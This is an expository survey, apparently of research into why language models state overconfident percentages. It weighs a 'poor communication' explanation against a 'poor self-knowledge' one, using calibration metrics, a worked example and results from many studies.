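# Whether poor communication or poor self-knowledge explains miscalibrated confidence in language models

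## Miscalibrated confidence and two explanations for it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A user can ask the model how sure it is of an answer, and it will reply with a percentage, a category such as "high", or a hedging phrase such as "it appears". This reply is the model's stated confidence, which researchers often call "verbalized confidence". Reliable percentages would be useful because a doctor or an engineer could act on the answers given at 95 percent and check the ones given at 60.

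The confidence figures that language models state are usually unreliable, and the errors are mostly toward overconfidence. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave school mathematics problems to four models. The models mostly stated confidence between 80 and 100 percent, often in multiples of five, and at each level the share of correct answers was much lower than the stated confidence. Those models are now old, but the problem persists. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) measured calibration errors of up to 44 percent in five commercial models. They also cite a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which chatbots had to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time, hedged in 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer.

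There are two main explanations for miscalibrated confidence. The first is poor communication, where the model has a usable estimate of its own reliability but doesn't express it accurately in the number or phrase that the user sees. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for this view in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They conclude from readings of the internal activity of fairly small models that miscalibrated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The second is poor self-knowledge, where the model has at best a weak estimate of its own reliability. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) come closest to this position in *Generalized Correctness Models*. In their tests, a model generally predicted the correctness of its own answers no better than an unrelated model did.

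The two explanations imply different remedies. If the model has the estimate but reports it badly, a better prompt, a better answer format or a direct reading of the model's internal state should recover it. If the model lacks the estimate, no change of prompt or answer format will produce it, and the information has to come from outside the model, for instance from a record of which past answers were right.

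A miscalibrated percentage does not by itself show whether the model estimated its confidence badly or communicated it badly. Ulmer and colleagues point out that verbalized uncertainty can either communicate an estimate that a separate method produced or estimate and communicate at once. When a user asks a chatbot for a percentage, the same piece of text does both. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that this percentage is itself generated text, and that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. Their position paper reports no experiment on this point and comes from a company with a commercial interest in the alternative it recommends. Xiong and colleagues suggest more tentatively that models may be imitating people, since the multiples of five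 look like a human habit. Imitation would explain why the stated percentage does not track accuracy, but not whether a better estimate exists elsewhere in the model.

### Calibration, discrimination and recalibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, as are 30 percent of those it gives with 30 percent confidence. In symbols, Pr(right | confidence = p) = p for every value of p that the model uses. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

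The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of them that are right, and conf(b) their average confidence. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Papers calculate ECE differently, so a value of 0.10 in one is not quite the same quantity as 0.10 in another. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with the same number of predictions in each. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) weights each bin by its share of the answers and describes the error as squared.

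ECE has a larger weakness, which Tian and colleagues illustrate with yes-or-no questions. A system that guesses at random and assigns 50 percent confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

What that system lacks is discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses to do so. Xiong and colleagues call the same property failure prediction. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because only the order matters, AUROC ignores calibration entirely. (Tian and colleagues also give a figure labelled AUC,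 but theirs is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. It rises with a model's plain accuracy, so it is not comparable with AUROC.)

The Brier score combines the two properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

To recalibrate a model, someone marks a batch of its answers as right or wrong, fits a fixed mapping from old confidence values to better ones, and applies the mapping to new answers. Temperature scaling fits a single number that pulls all confidences toward the middle or pushes them away from it, while isotonic regression allows any mapping that never reverses their order. No recalibration method can create discrimination, because two answers with the same old confidence always get the same new one.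 The mapping also depends on the marked answers, which the model itself may never have had access to, so Xiao and colleagues treat recalibration as a way of adding information from the model's history.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 about the capitals of large countries (group A) and 50 about the founding dates of small towns (group B). It gets 60 right, 45 in group A and 15 in group B.

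Suppose first that the model states 95 percent every time. All the answers land in one bin, with average confidence of 0.95 and accuracy of 0.60, so ECE is 0.35. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.50.

Suppose instead that the model states 99 percent for group A and 91 percent for group B. The gap is 0.09 in group A and 0.61 in group B, and the average is again 0.35. A user would hardly notice the difference between this model and one that always states 95. But its AUROC is 0.81. Of the 60 × 40 = 2,400 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 (45 × 35) and the lower in 75 (15 × 5), and the other 750 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81.

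| Confidence for group A / group B | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 95 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 60 / 60, after recalibrating 95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 99 / 91 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 90 / 30, after recalibrating 99 and 91 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

Recalibration fixes the model that states 99 and 91. Mapping 99 to 90 and 91 to 30 makes its confidences both calibrated and useful. This requires a more flexible mapping than temperature scaling, which can lower 91 toward 50 but never below it. For the model that always states 95, the best available mapping turns 95 into 60, which matches its average accuracy but doesn't help find the forty wrong answers.

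Overconfidence alone is therefore weak evidence for either explanation over the other. Both models are overconfident by the same amount, but one of them separates its good answers from its bad ones fairly well. The model that always states 95 is the one worth investigating. If something inside it separates group A from group B, its stated confidence leaves that information out; otherwise, it had no such information to report.

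### Internal signals

Most of the experiments need a broad definition of an internal signal, which includes any quantity computed from a model, other than its stated confidence, that gives information about whether its answer is right. Some of these quantities can be computed from the model's outputs alone, while others require access to its workings.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. But Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, note that if a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the model strongly favors the claim. Token probability can also overstate confidence in a claim. Xiong and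 colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which every word follows naturally from the words before it. Multiple-choice questions avoid much of the paraphrase problem because each answer can be a single letter.

P(True) turns every question into a case of that kind. Kadavath and colleagues had a model produce an answer, showed it the answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of the token for "true". Other researchers use "yes" and "no". The resulting probability applies to the claim rather than its wording. But it still comes from token probabilities, and a model that writes "I am 95 percent sure" may assign a quite different probability to "true".

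Sampling agreement needs no access to probabilities. One puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how many of the answers match the answer under assessment:

agreement = (number of sampled answers that match) / (number of samples)

Kadavath and colleagues use the example question "Who was the third president of the United States?" The five sampled answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. Jefferson appears in two of the five samples, an agreement of 0.4, and Monroe appears in one, an agreement of 0.2.

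Semantic entropy summarizes the same kind of sample in one number for the whole question. To compute it, we group the answers by meaning, so that "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" count together, and then calculate −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If all five samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. For the five presidents above, it is about 1.33 (with natural logarithms), close to the 1.61 for five entirely different answers. High entropy suggests that the model has not settled on an answer. Neither measure can catch an error that the model repeats in every sample, as it may with a popular misconception.

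The remaining signals come from hidden states. As a model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long, to the next layer. This list is the hidden state at that layer and token. The model's output depends on these lists, but no single number in them has an obvious meaning, so researchers train a small predictor, called a probe, to read some property from them. For the simplest probe, they record the hidden state h for many questions, mark the model's answers right or wrong, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. If the fitted formula also works on new questions, the hidden states contain information about correctness that a weighted sum can extract.

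Suppose such a probe, or sampling agreement, gives clearly higher values to group A than to group B in the model that always states 95. Then there was information that the stated number left out. A negative result is harder to interpret, because another signal might still separate the groups.

### Early work on asking models for confidence

In May 2022, Lin and colleagues published the first of the four studies that most of the later work builds on. They trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic questions, either as a percentage or in words, and believed they were the first to show a model doing this in a calibrated way. Each training example had a question, GPT-3's answer, and a target confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They trained the model on addition and subtraction, where its median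 accuracy was 21 percent, and tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below a given number, where its median accuracy was 65 percent.

On those test questions, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for token probability and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than the constant guess (0.155 against 0.153), and token probability did better than both, with a score of 0.104.

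Lin and colleagues also made an early version of the communication argument. They suggested that GPT-3 was learning to express uncertainty it already had, partly because fifty examples in the prompt, which seem too few to teach a new skill, worked almost as well as training on thousands. They called the evidence tentative, and their caution was fair because the training targets were accuracies for whole types of question. The training therefore rewarded GPT-3 for recognizing hard types of question, which a model can do without being able to identify which of its individual answers are wrong.

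Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. P(True) also separated right from wrong answers, though it was poorly calibrated unless the prompt contained worked examples. Adding more examples mainly improved calibration and raised AUROC much less, so P(True) could largely separate right from wrong answers before it was well calibrated.

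They also trained an extra output on the model to predict, before it produces an answer, the probability that it will answer a question correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". When trained on trivia, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions but only 0.606 on a passage-completion task. The evidence for the paper's optimistic title comes from token probabilities and this trained output. The group also tried having models state P(IK) as a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early tests and set that approach aside.

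Most of those models had not yet gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer and turns a text predictor into something like ChatGPT. In a brief test on RLHF models, Kadavath and colleagues found token probabilities that looked badly miscalibrated, though a single temperature adjustment largely fixed them. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence RLHF models stated was often better calibrated than confidence estimated from their output probabilities. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, ECE was 0.140 for confidence estimated by repeated sampling and 0.068 for a stated percentage. Their measure of how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones was similar for the two methods, at 0.869 and 0.879, so the stated percentage was better scaled but about equally informative.

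A month later, Xiong and colleagues tested a wider set of prompts and tasks and scored calibration and discrimination separately. Suitable prompts could cut ECE substantially, but predicting which answers would be wrong remained hard. They report that methods with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than methods without it, with AUROC rising from 0.522 to 0.605 in the comparison they cite. Both figures are close to guessing. This is roughly what we would expect if the models had little self-knowledge to report, although it is evidence only against the particular signals they tried.

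### Four claims within the communication explanation

"The model knows but does not tell" contains at least four claims, and each can be false while others are true.

1. Existence: information about whether the answer is right is present inside the model.
2. Specificity: the information concerns this model's own chances and not only the difficulty of the question.
3. Use: the model's own computation draws on the information for something.
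4. Loss: the stated confidence fails to carry it.

Existence is the easiest claim to support, but it shows the least on its own. A probe could reach the AUROC of 0.81 in the worked example just by separating questions about capitals of large countries from questions about founding dates of small towns. Someone who knew nothing about the model could do the same by reading the questions.

Specificity therefore needs separate evidence. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a model trained to predict P(IK) might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer the question itself. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models on trivia questions that only one of the two got right. The models had the same design but different training text. The average P(IK) was 0.46 to 0.48 for the model that was right and about 0.41 for the model that was wrong. Some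 of the signal was therefore specific to the model, but the difference is small. In the worked example, a model with specific information would be more confident on the fifteen questions in group B that it can answer than on the rest of the group, even though all of them look equally hard.

A model that accurately reported how hard questions are in general would be enough for a user who only wants trustworthy percentages. But the claim that a model knows its own limits requires evidence that its confidence reflects more than general difficulty.

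Probes are least able to settle the claim about use. A hidden state contains information that the model needs for other work, such as how rare the words in the question are, and some of it correlates with wrong answers, as word rarity does. A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong can turn such a feature into a good predictor of errors even if the model never treats it as a sign of unreliability. Miao and Ungar write that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong, and they put the verb in quotation marks. A probe that predicts accuracy supports the claim of existence, but saying that the model knows this also requires evidence about use. That evidence has to come from changing the internal signal and observing the effects, or from behavior such as declining to answer.

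The model that states 99 and 91 has a high ECE, but its stated confidence is enough to tell group A from group B. This is a communication fault because the scale is wrong, but nothing needs to be recovered from the model's hidden states. Communication loses information in the stronger sense only if the internal signal discriminates better than the stated confidence on the same answers.

The two positions conflict less than their slogans suggest. Miao and Ungar claim that a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is correct, and that this information is lost when the model states its confidence. Xiao and colleagues build models that predict correctness, but they deny that the information is specific to the language model giving the answer. Both could be right about what they measured if the information in the hidden states is mostly about how hard the question is.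 Both explanations could also be partly true of the same model. If stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.60 and the best internal signal reaches 0.80, poor reporting accounts for the gap between them, and missing information accounts for the gap between 0.80 and the best achievable score.

### What each explanation predicts

| Kind of experiment | If the report loses the information | If there is little to report |
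|---|---|---|
| Comparing stated confidence with token probability, P(True) or sampling agreement | Another signal has a clearly higher AUROC on the same answers | All the signals are weak on the same questions |
| Changing the scale or the prompt | A better format raises AUROC | The numbers move and ECE may fall, but AUROC stays put |
| Doubt expressed in words | The wording is firm even where repeated answers disagree | Where the wording is firm and wrong, repeated answers agree too |
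| Probing hidden states | A probe beats stated confidence, including on new subjects | A probe adds little, or works only on the kind of question it was trained on |
| Intervening on the computation | Changing the internal signal changes behavior that depends on reliability | Confidence can be pushed up or down, but equally for right and wrong answers |
| Observing behavior | The model declines, checks or revises more often when it is wrong, despite high stated confidence | Behavior tracks errors no better than the stated number |
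| Prediction by other models | A model predicts its own errors better than an equally capable outsider | The outsider does as well |
| Training | A few examples are enough, and the gain carries over to new subjects | Training needs many marked answers, and the gain stays close to them |

These are tendencies, not strict deductions, and the rows bear on different claims. Prediction by other models tests specificity and provides almost no evidence about loss. Probing bears on existence and, when the probe outperforms the stated number, also on loss. Training is the most ambiguous row because a model can learn something new about its own reliability from marked answers. Success after training is therefore compatible with either explanation, unless the training was too slight to have taught the model much.

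A probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the model stating a percentage has usually been given none. The probe's ECE is therefore almost certain to be lower than that of the stated confidence, whichever explanation is right. A fairer test recalibrates the stated confidence on the same marked answers before comparing ECE, or compares AUROC, which this recalibration leaves nearly unchanged.

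## Comparing stated confidence with probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest test of the communication explanation needs only a model's answers and the probabilities behind them. Researchers ask the model a set of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and score each answer both by the model's stated confidence and by token probability, P(True), sampling agreement or semantic entropy. If the communication explanation is right, at least one of these other signals should have a clearly higher AUROC than stated confidence.

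Which signal performs best in these comparisons depends on the model, the number of samples and, for token probability, the exact text before the answer.

### How closely stated confidence follows the other signals

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 30 openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. In eight of these, the model chose from a fixed set of options, such as when judging whether a sentence was grammatical. The model gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer, and the researchers compared that score with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

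The two signals were only weakly related. When the researchers averaged each signal over a whole task and compared the averages across models, tasks and prompts, the correlation was 0.48 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The question-by-question correlation averaged 0.135, and only this figure matters to someone deciding which answers to check.

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned versions had a slightly higher average correlation (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be chance), but their stated confidence was much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. Their token probabilities were also worse calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.29 against 0.13 to 0.14 for the base models. Stated confidence and token probabilities were therefore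 off by about the same amount in the instruction-tuned models, so these models did not have well-calibrated token probabilities that their stated confidence failed to convey.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to text. This is close to the communication explanation, but a low correlation between stated confidence and token probability is weak evidence for it, because the correlation would also be low if token probability were the noisier signal. They don't report which signal better identifies wrong answers.

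They also found that stated confidence follows token probability more closely than it follows entropy, although this result comes from one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Across eight tasks and two prompts, stated confidence rose with token probability in 15 of 16 cases, but rose as entropy fell in only five. The comparison is flawed because, for entropy, the researchers asked for the model's confidence in every option separately and used the average instead of its confidence in its chosen answer. A model that is sure of one option in four should give the other three low scores, so its average will be low when its entropy is low. This may explain some of the cases in which stated confidence fell as entropy fell.

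The same paper has a better test on open-ended questions, using semantic entropy computed from five sampled answers. On trivia, the correlation between stated confidence and low entropy ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 in the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models. On questions about a passage, the correlation was below 0.1 for most of these models. Stated confidence can therefore track entropy fairly well on questions with short factual answers.

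### Which signal finds the wrong answers

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the signals by how well they sort right answers from wrong ones. They fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance and tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics. Their main tool splits the Brier score into three parts:

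Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower is better. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall share of right answers, and no confidence signal can change it. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between bins of confidence:

resolution = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (acc(b) − a)²

Resolution ranges from zero, for a signal that puts every answer in one bin, to the value of the uncertainty term, for a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

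On the 842 questions where all the signals were available, the models were right 28 percent of the time, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.202.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence was the least informative signal, but anyone choosing by ECE would have picked it. Its ECE was low because the recalibrated confidence stayed close to average accuracy and rarely went above 50 percent. Some of its resolution may also come from the recalibration itself. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated separately for each model and task, which is enough to give easy tasks higher values than hard ones.

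Sampling agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, as the communication explanation predicts. But its resolution was still less than a third of the maximum possible, 0.202. Every signal in the table lacked most of the information a user would need to identify the wrong answers.

It is unclear whether the twofold advantage would hold with a different prompt. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The resolution figure for stated confidence comes only from the five labels. They had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between formats, but found 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. However, the formats differed by more than wording, and 87 percent of the numerical responses were 90 or above, which leaves little variation to correlate. *Verbal Confidence Saturation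 in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar ceiling in other small models, with only 3 to 13 percent of responses below the top value and AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

Token probability also depends on the prompt, which affects older comparisons. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets.

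Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed only the question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this change reversed which signal was better by more than sampling error could explain. Most of the effect came from the prompt's instruction to give only a short answer. This is likely because a chat model given only the question tends to begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right.

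It seems fairer to measure the answer's probability given the original prompt, because that is the prompt the model was answering. Measured this way, token probability outperforms stated confidence by 0.055, which modestly supports the communication explanation. A researcher who used the bare question instead would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same answers.

The ranking of these measures can also differ between related models. On images of colorectal tissue, *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a slightly higher AUROC for stated confidence than for label probability in Gemma-3 (0.709 versus 0.690 on images from an outside source). In MedGemma, label probability did better on the validation images, though the paper cautions that this result is uncertain.

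### Where stated confidence does as well or better

The communication explanation fits reasoning models less well, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. They sampled up to eight answers per question and measured how much the answers agreed, the average confidence the model stated when it gave the majority answer, and the simple average of these two measures. The table gives the AUROC of each measure.

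| Subject | Stated, one sample | Stated, eight samples | Agreement, eight samples | Both, two samples | Both, eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

With equal numbers of samples, stated confidence did better on average in all three groups. Agreement did better on a few tasks, notably law (0.668 against 0.594 with eight samples) and a set of 60 competition mathematics problems (0.900 against 0.817). Agreement across eight samples also beat a single stated number, but used eight times as much compute.

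In science and engineering, the combined columns show that stated confidence and sampling agreement each contained information that the other lacked. Adding stated confidence to agreement over eight samples raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.820. It should have helped little if stated confidence were only a degraded copy of agreement. Adding agreement to stated confidence also raised AUROC, from 0.783 to 0.820.

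Del and colleagues suggest why reasoning models might differ. When a model tries and discards several solutions in its working, one sample may show uncertainty that would take several samples to see in another model. That working is then part of the model's input text when it states its confidence.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found an even larger lead for stated confidence in a much smaller study. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 trivia questions, and dropped one whose reference answer was disputed. Confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples.

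These figures are fragile because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. Moving one error from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower AUROC by more than 0.1. Three samples also allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so what they call P(True) is a number the model wrote when asked about its answer in a second call. They were therefore comparing two kinds of stated confidence. The number from the second call did worse than the original stated confidence for DeepSeek (0.920) and better for Sonnet (0.959).

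Rewording the question had a milder effect in the study by Meyer and colleagues than in the one by Ghosh and colleagues. Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again, once with a paraphrased question and once with a question about the probability that the answer was wrong. Scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, but the scores of 4 to 9 percent of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

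They also found that automatic marking had rejected seven correct answers across the two models, some because of how a name was written. Marking a correct answer wrong makes a model look overconfident. This matters most for strong models, which make so few real errors that a handful of marking mistakes can change the result.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra samples matched the wrong answer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023) had already warned that a model might repeat the same nonsensical answer every time, and added questions about the answer's correctness to catch such cases.

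If DeepSeek had reported its sampling agreement perfectly, it would have stated complete confidence in four of its nine wrong answers. It would still have been badly overconfident on those four questions, despite flawless communication, because the error was in what it had learned. For errors of this kind, sampling agreement supports the self-knowledge explanation, unless some other signal identifies them.

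### Whether a model can describe its own range of answers

A percentage is a narrow way to report uncertainty, and a model might do better by describing the alternatives. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can summarize all the answers it would give to a question and how likely each one is. For the question about the third president, a good summary might be "probably Thomas Jefferson, but possibly James Monroe or John Adams". The final version, *SelfReflect*, appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

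The score they developed, also called SelfReflect, tests whether a summary is as informative as a large set of real samples. It works as follows:

1. Draw 50 answers from the model.
2. Draw another answer and hide one of its words.
3. Ask a second model, the judge, to predict the hidden word from the question, the rest of the answer and the 50 samples.
4. Ask the judge again, with the summary in place of the samples.
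5. Measure the distance between the judge's two sets of word probabilities, and average over many words, answers and questions.

In symbols, with q for the question, s for the summary, A for the 50 samples, B_i for the hidden word and B_−i for the rest of the answer:

score = E[ W( p(B_i | q, s, B_−i), p(B_i | q, A, B_−i) ) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A summary that contains everything the samples do would score zero. In practice, scores stay well above zero, and people who summarized samples by hand scored 0.090. The metric is still sensitive to small omissions. In 94 percent of cases, it gave a complete summary a better score than one that left out some possibilities.

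Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 models on three sets of factual questions. As a baseline, they scored each model's ordinary single answer as if it were a summary of all the possibilities. Asking for such a summary improved the score by at most 0.001, or 0.002 if the model was asked to reason first, and in most models both requests made the score worse. For Gemma 3 27B, the score rose from a baseline of 0.100 to 0.113 with the requested summary and 0.120 with reasoning added (lower is better). Four reasoning models did no better. The final version of the paper adds that explicit fine-tuning also failed.

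Part of the reason is that a single answer is often the ideal summary, since most of the larger models gave the same answer every time to about half the questions or more. The requested summaries also contained false doubt. For 36 percent of all the questions, Qwen2.5 72B listed several possibilities in the summary it wrote after reasoning, even though its samples all gave the same answer.

The results changed when the researchers gave each model its own samples to summarize. With 20 samples, all of the 16 models except the smallest (half a billion parameters) beat the baseline, by 0.004 to 0.008. These differences are small, but on one set of questions Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.088 from its samples, about the same as the people who did the task by hand.

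So the models could describe a range of answers in words, but they lacked the range itself. Neither poor communication nor poor self-knowledge explains this well. Anyone could recover the range by running the model 20 times, yet nothing suggests that the model had access to it when writing a single summary.

### Extraction and access

Whenever an internal signal has a higher AUROC than stated confidence, an outsider can extract information about the model's errors from that signal, but the model may not have been able to use that information in its report.

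Sampling agreement is measured across many separate runs, so a model stating its confidence in one run would have to estimate how the others would turn out. The model does compute token probabilities as it writes, but the software that runs it uses them to pick a token and then passes back only that token. Later steps can still draw on hidden states from earlier ones, from which the model might partly reconstruct how probable its answer was. Zhang and colleagues told three models to make their stated confidence reflect their token probabilities. The correlation between the two went from 0.266 to 0.223, a change within the range of chance.

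A stated number can also be useful without reporting any such signal, since it may reflect only how hard the question looks. Kim and Kang found some evidence for this by replacing the models' answers with ones they supplied and asking only for the confidence. The models gave nearly the same confidence to correct answers as to plausible wrong ones, and tended to favor the wrong answers they had given themselves. In these small models, at least, the stated number seems to depend more on the question than on whether the answer is right.

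## Experiments that change how numerical confidence is asked for

Researchers can test whether the way of asking loses information by keeping the questions and answers the same, changing only the format in which the model states its confidence, and comparing AUROC. A higher AUROC in the new format means the old format left out information the model could have reported. A lower ECE is much weaker evidence, because a format can lower ECE just by making the model state lower numbers, which has the same effect as recalibration.

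Few experiments meet these conditions exactly. Many report only ECE, and several let the answers change along with the format. Some formats also make the model do extra work before it states a number, so a better number may reflect a new estimate. Changes to the numerical scale come closest to a clean test because they don't add this work.

### Clustering on round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six main models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two LLaMA 4 models and two Qwen3 models. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). After each answer, the model had to "rate your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100", where 0 meant no confidence and 100 meant absolute certainty.

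Each model used only 15 to 28 of the scale's 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78.2 to 92.1 percent of its reports. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4 percent of questions and answered 79 percent of those correctly. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42.1 percent of questions and answered 85 percent of those correctly.

Dai and Wang also looked at the probabilities that two of the models assigned to possible confidence values. More than 92 percent of the probability among the top candidates was on multiples of five. They suggest that round numbers get more probability because they are common in training text. This explanation fits the figures, but Dai and Wang did not test it directly.

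Clustered reports can still be informative, as the earlier example of a model that states only 99 and 91 shows. LLaMA-4-Maverick spread its reports more evenly than GPT-5.2 but had a lower AUROC (0.84 against 0.88). Across the six models, AUROC on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so the reports contained a good deal of information despite the clustering.

However, some of these figures are inconsistent. Gemini was right on 78 percent of all questions and on 79 percent of those where it stated 100, so a report of 100 was almost uninformative. Because two thirds of its reports were 100, its average AUROC could not exceed about 0.62, even if it ranked all its other answers perfectly. The paper reports 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.69, but the paper reports 0.74.

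The accuracy figures are odd too. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 solved 78 percent of the GSM8K problems, whereas Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, measured 95 percent for LLaMA 3, a much older model. Other researchers have also found the clustering, but the smaller differences in Dai and Wang's paper need independent confirmation.

### Measuring the effect of the scale

Dai and Wang compared confidence scales mainly using meta-d′, a measure psychologists developed to study how well people judge their own decisions. In a typical experiment, a person decides whether a faint signal was present and then rates their confidence. The ordinary d′ measures how well the decisions separate signal from no signal. Meta-d′ measures how well the confidence ratings separate right decisions from wrong ones, in the same units as d′.

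The efficiency ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the decisions, and a lower ratio means that they reflect only part of it. This would be a good test of the communication explanation, because it compares the information a model used to choose its answer with the information in its confidence report.

Dai and Wang calculate meta-d′ as follows. They convert each report to a value between 0 and 1, choose a threshold (0.9 or 0.95), and call every report above it "high confidence". Then

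meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right answers with high confidence, F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong answers have high confidence, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37. If the two shares are equal, it is zero.

Researchers normally calculate d′ from the decisions themselves, which requires a choice between two alternatives that an open mathematics problem does not offer. Dai and Wang calculate it from the confidence scores, using the same formula as for the ratio's other term but with a different cut-off. Their ratio therefore compares the confidence scores with themselves, and a value of 0.92 does not mean that 92 percent of the information behind GPT-5.2's answers reached its confidence reports.

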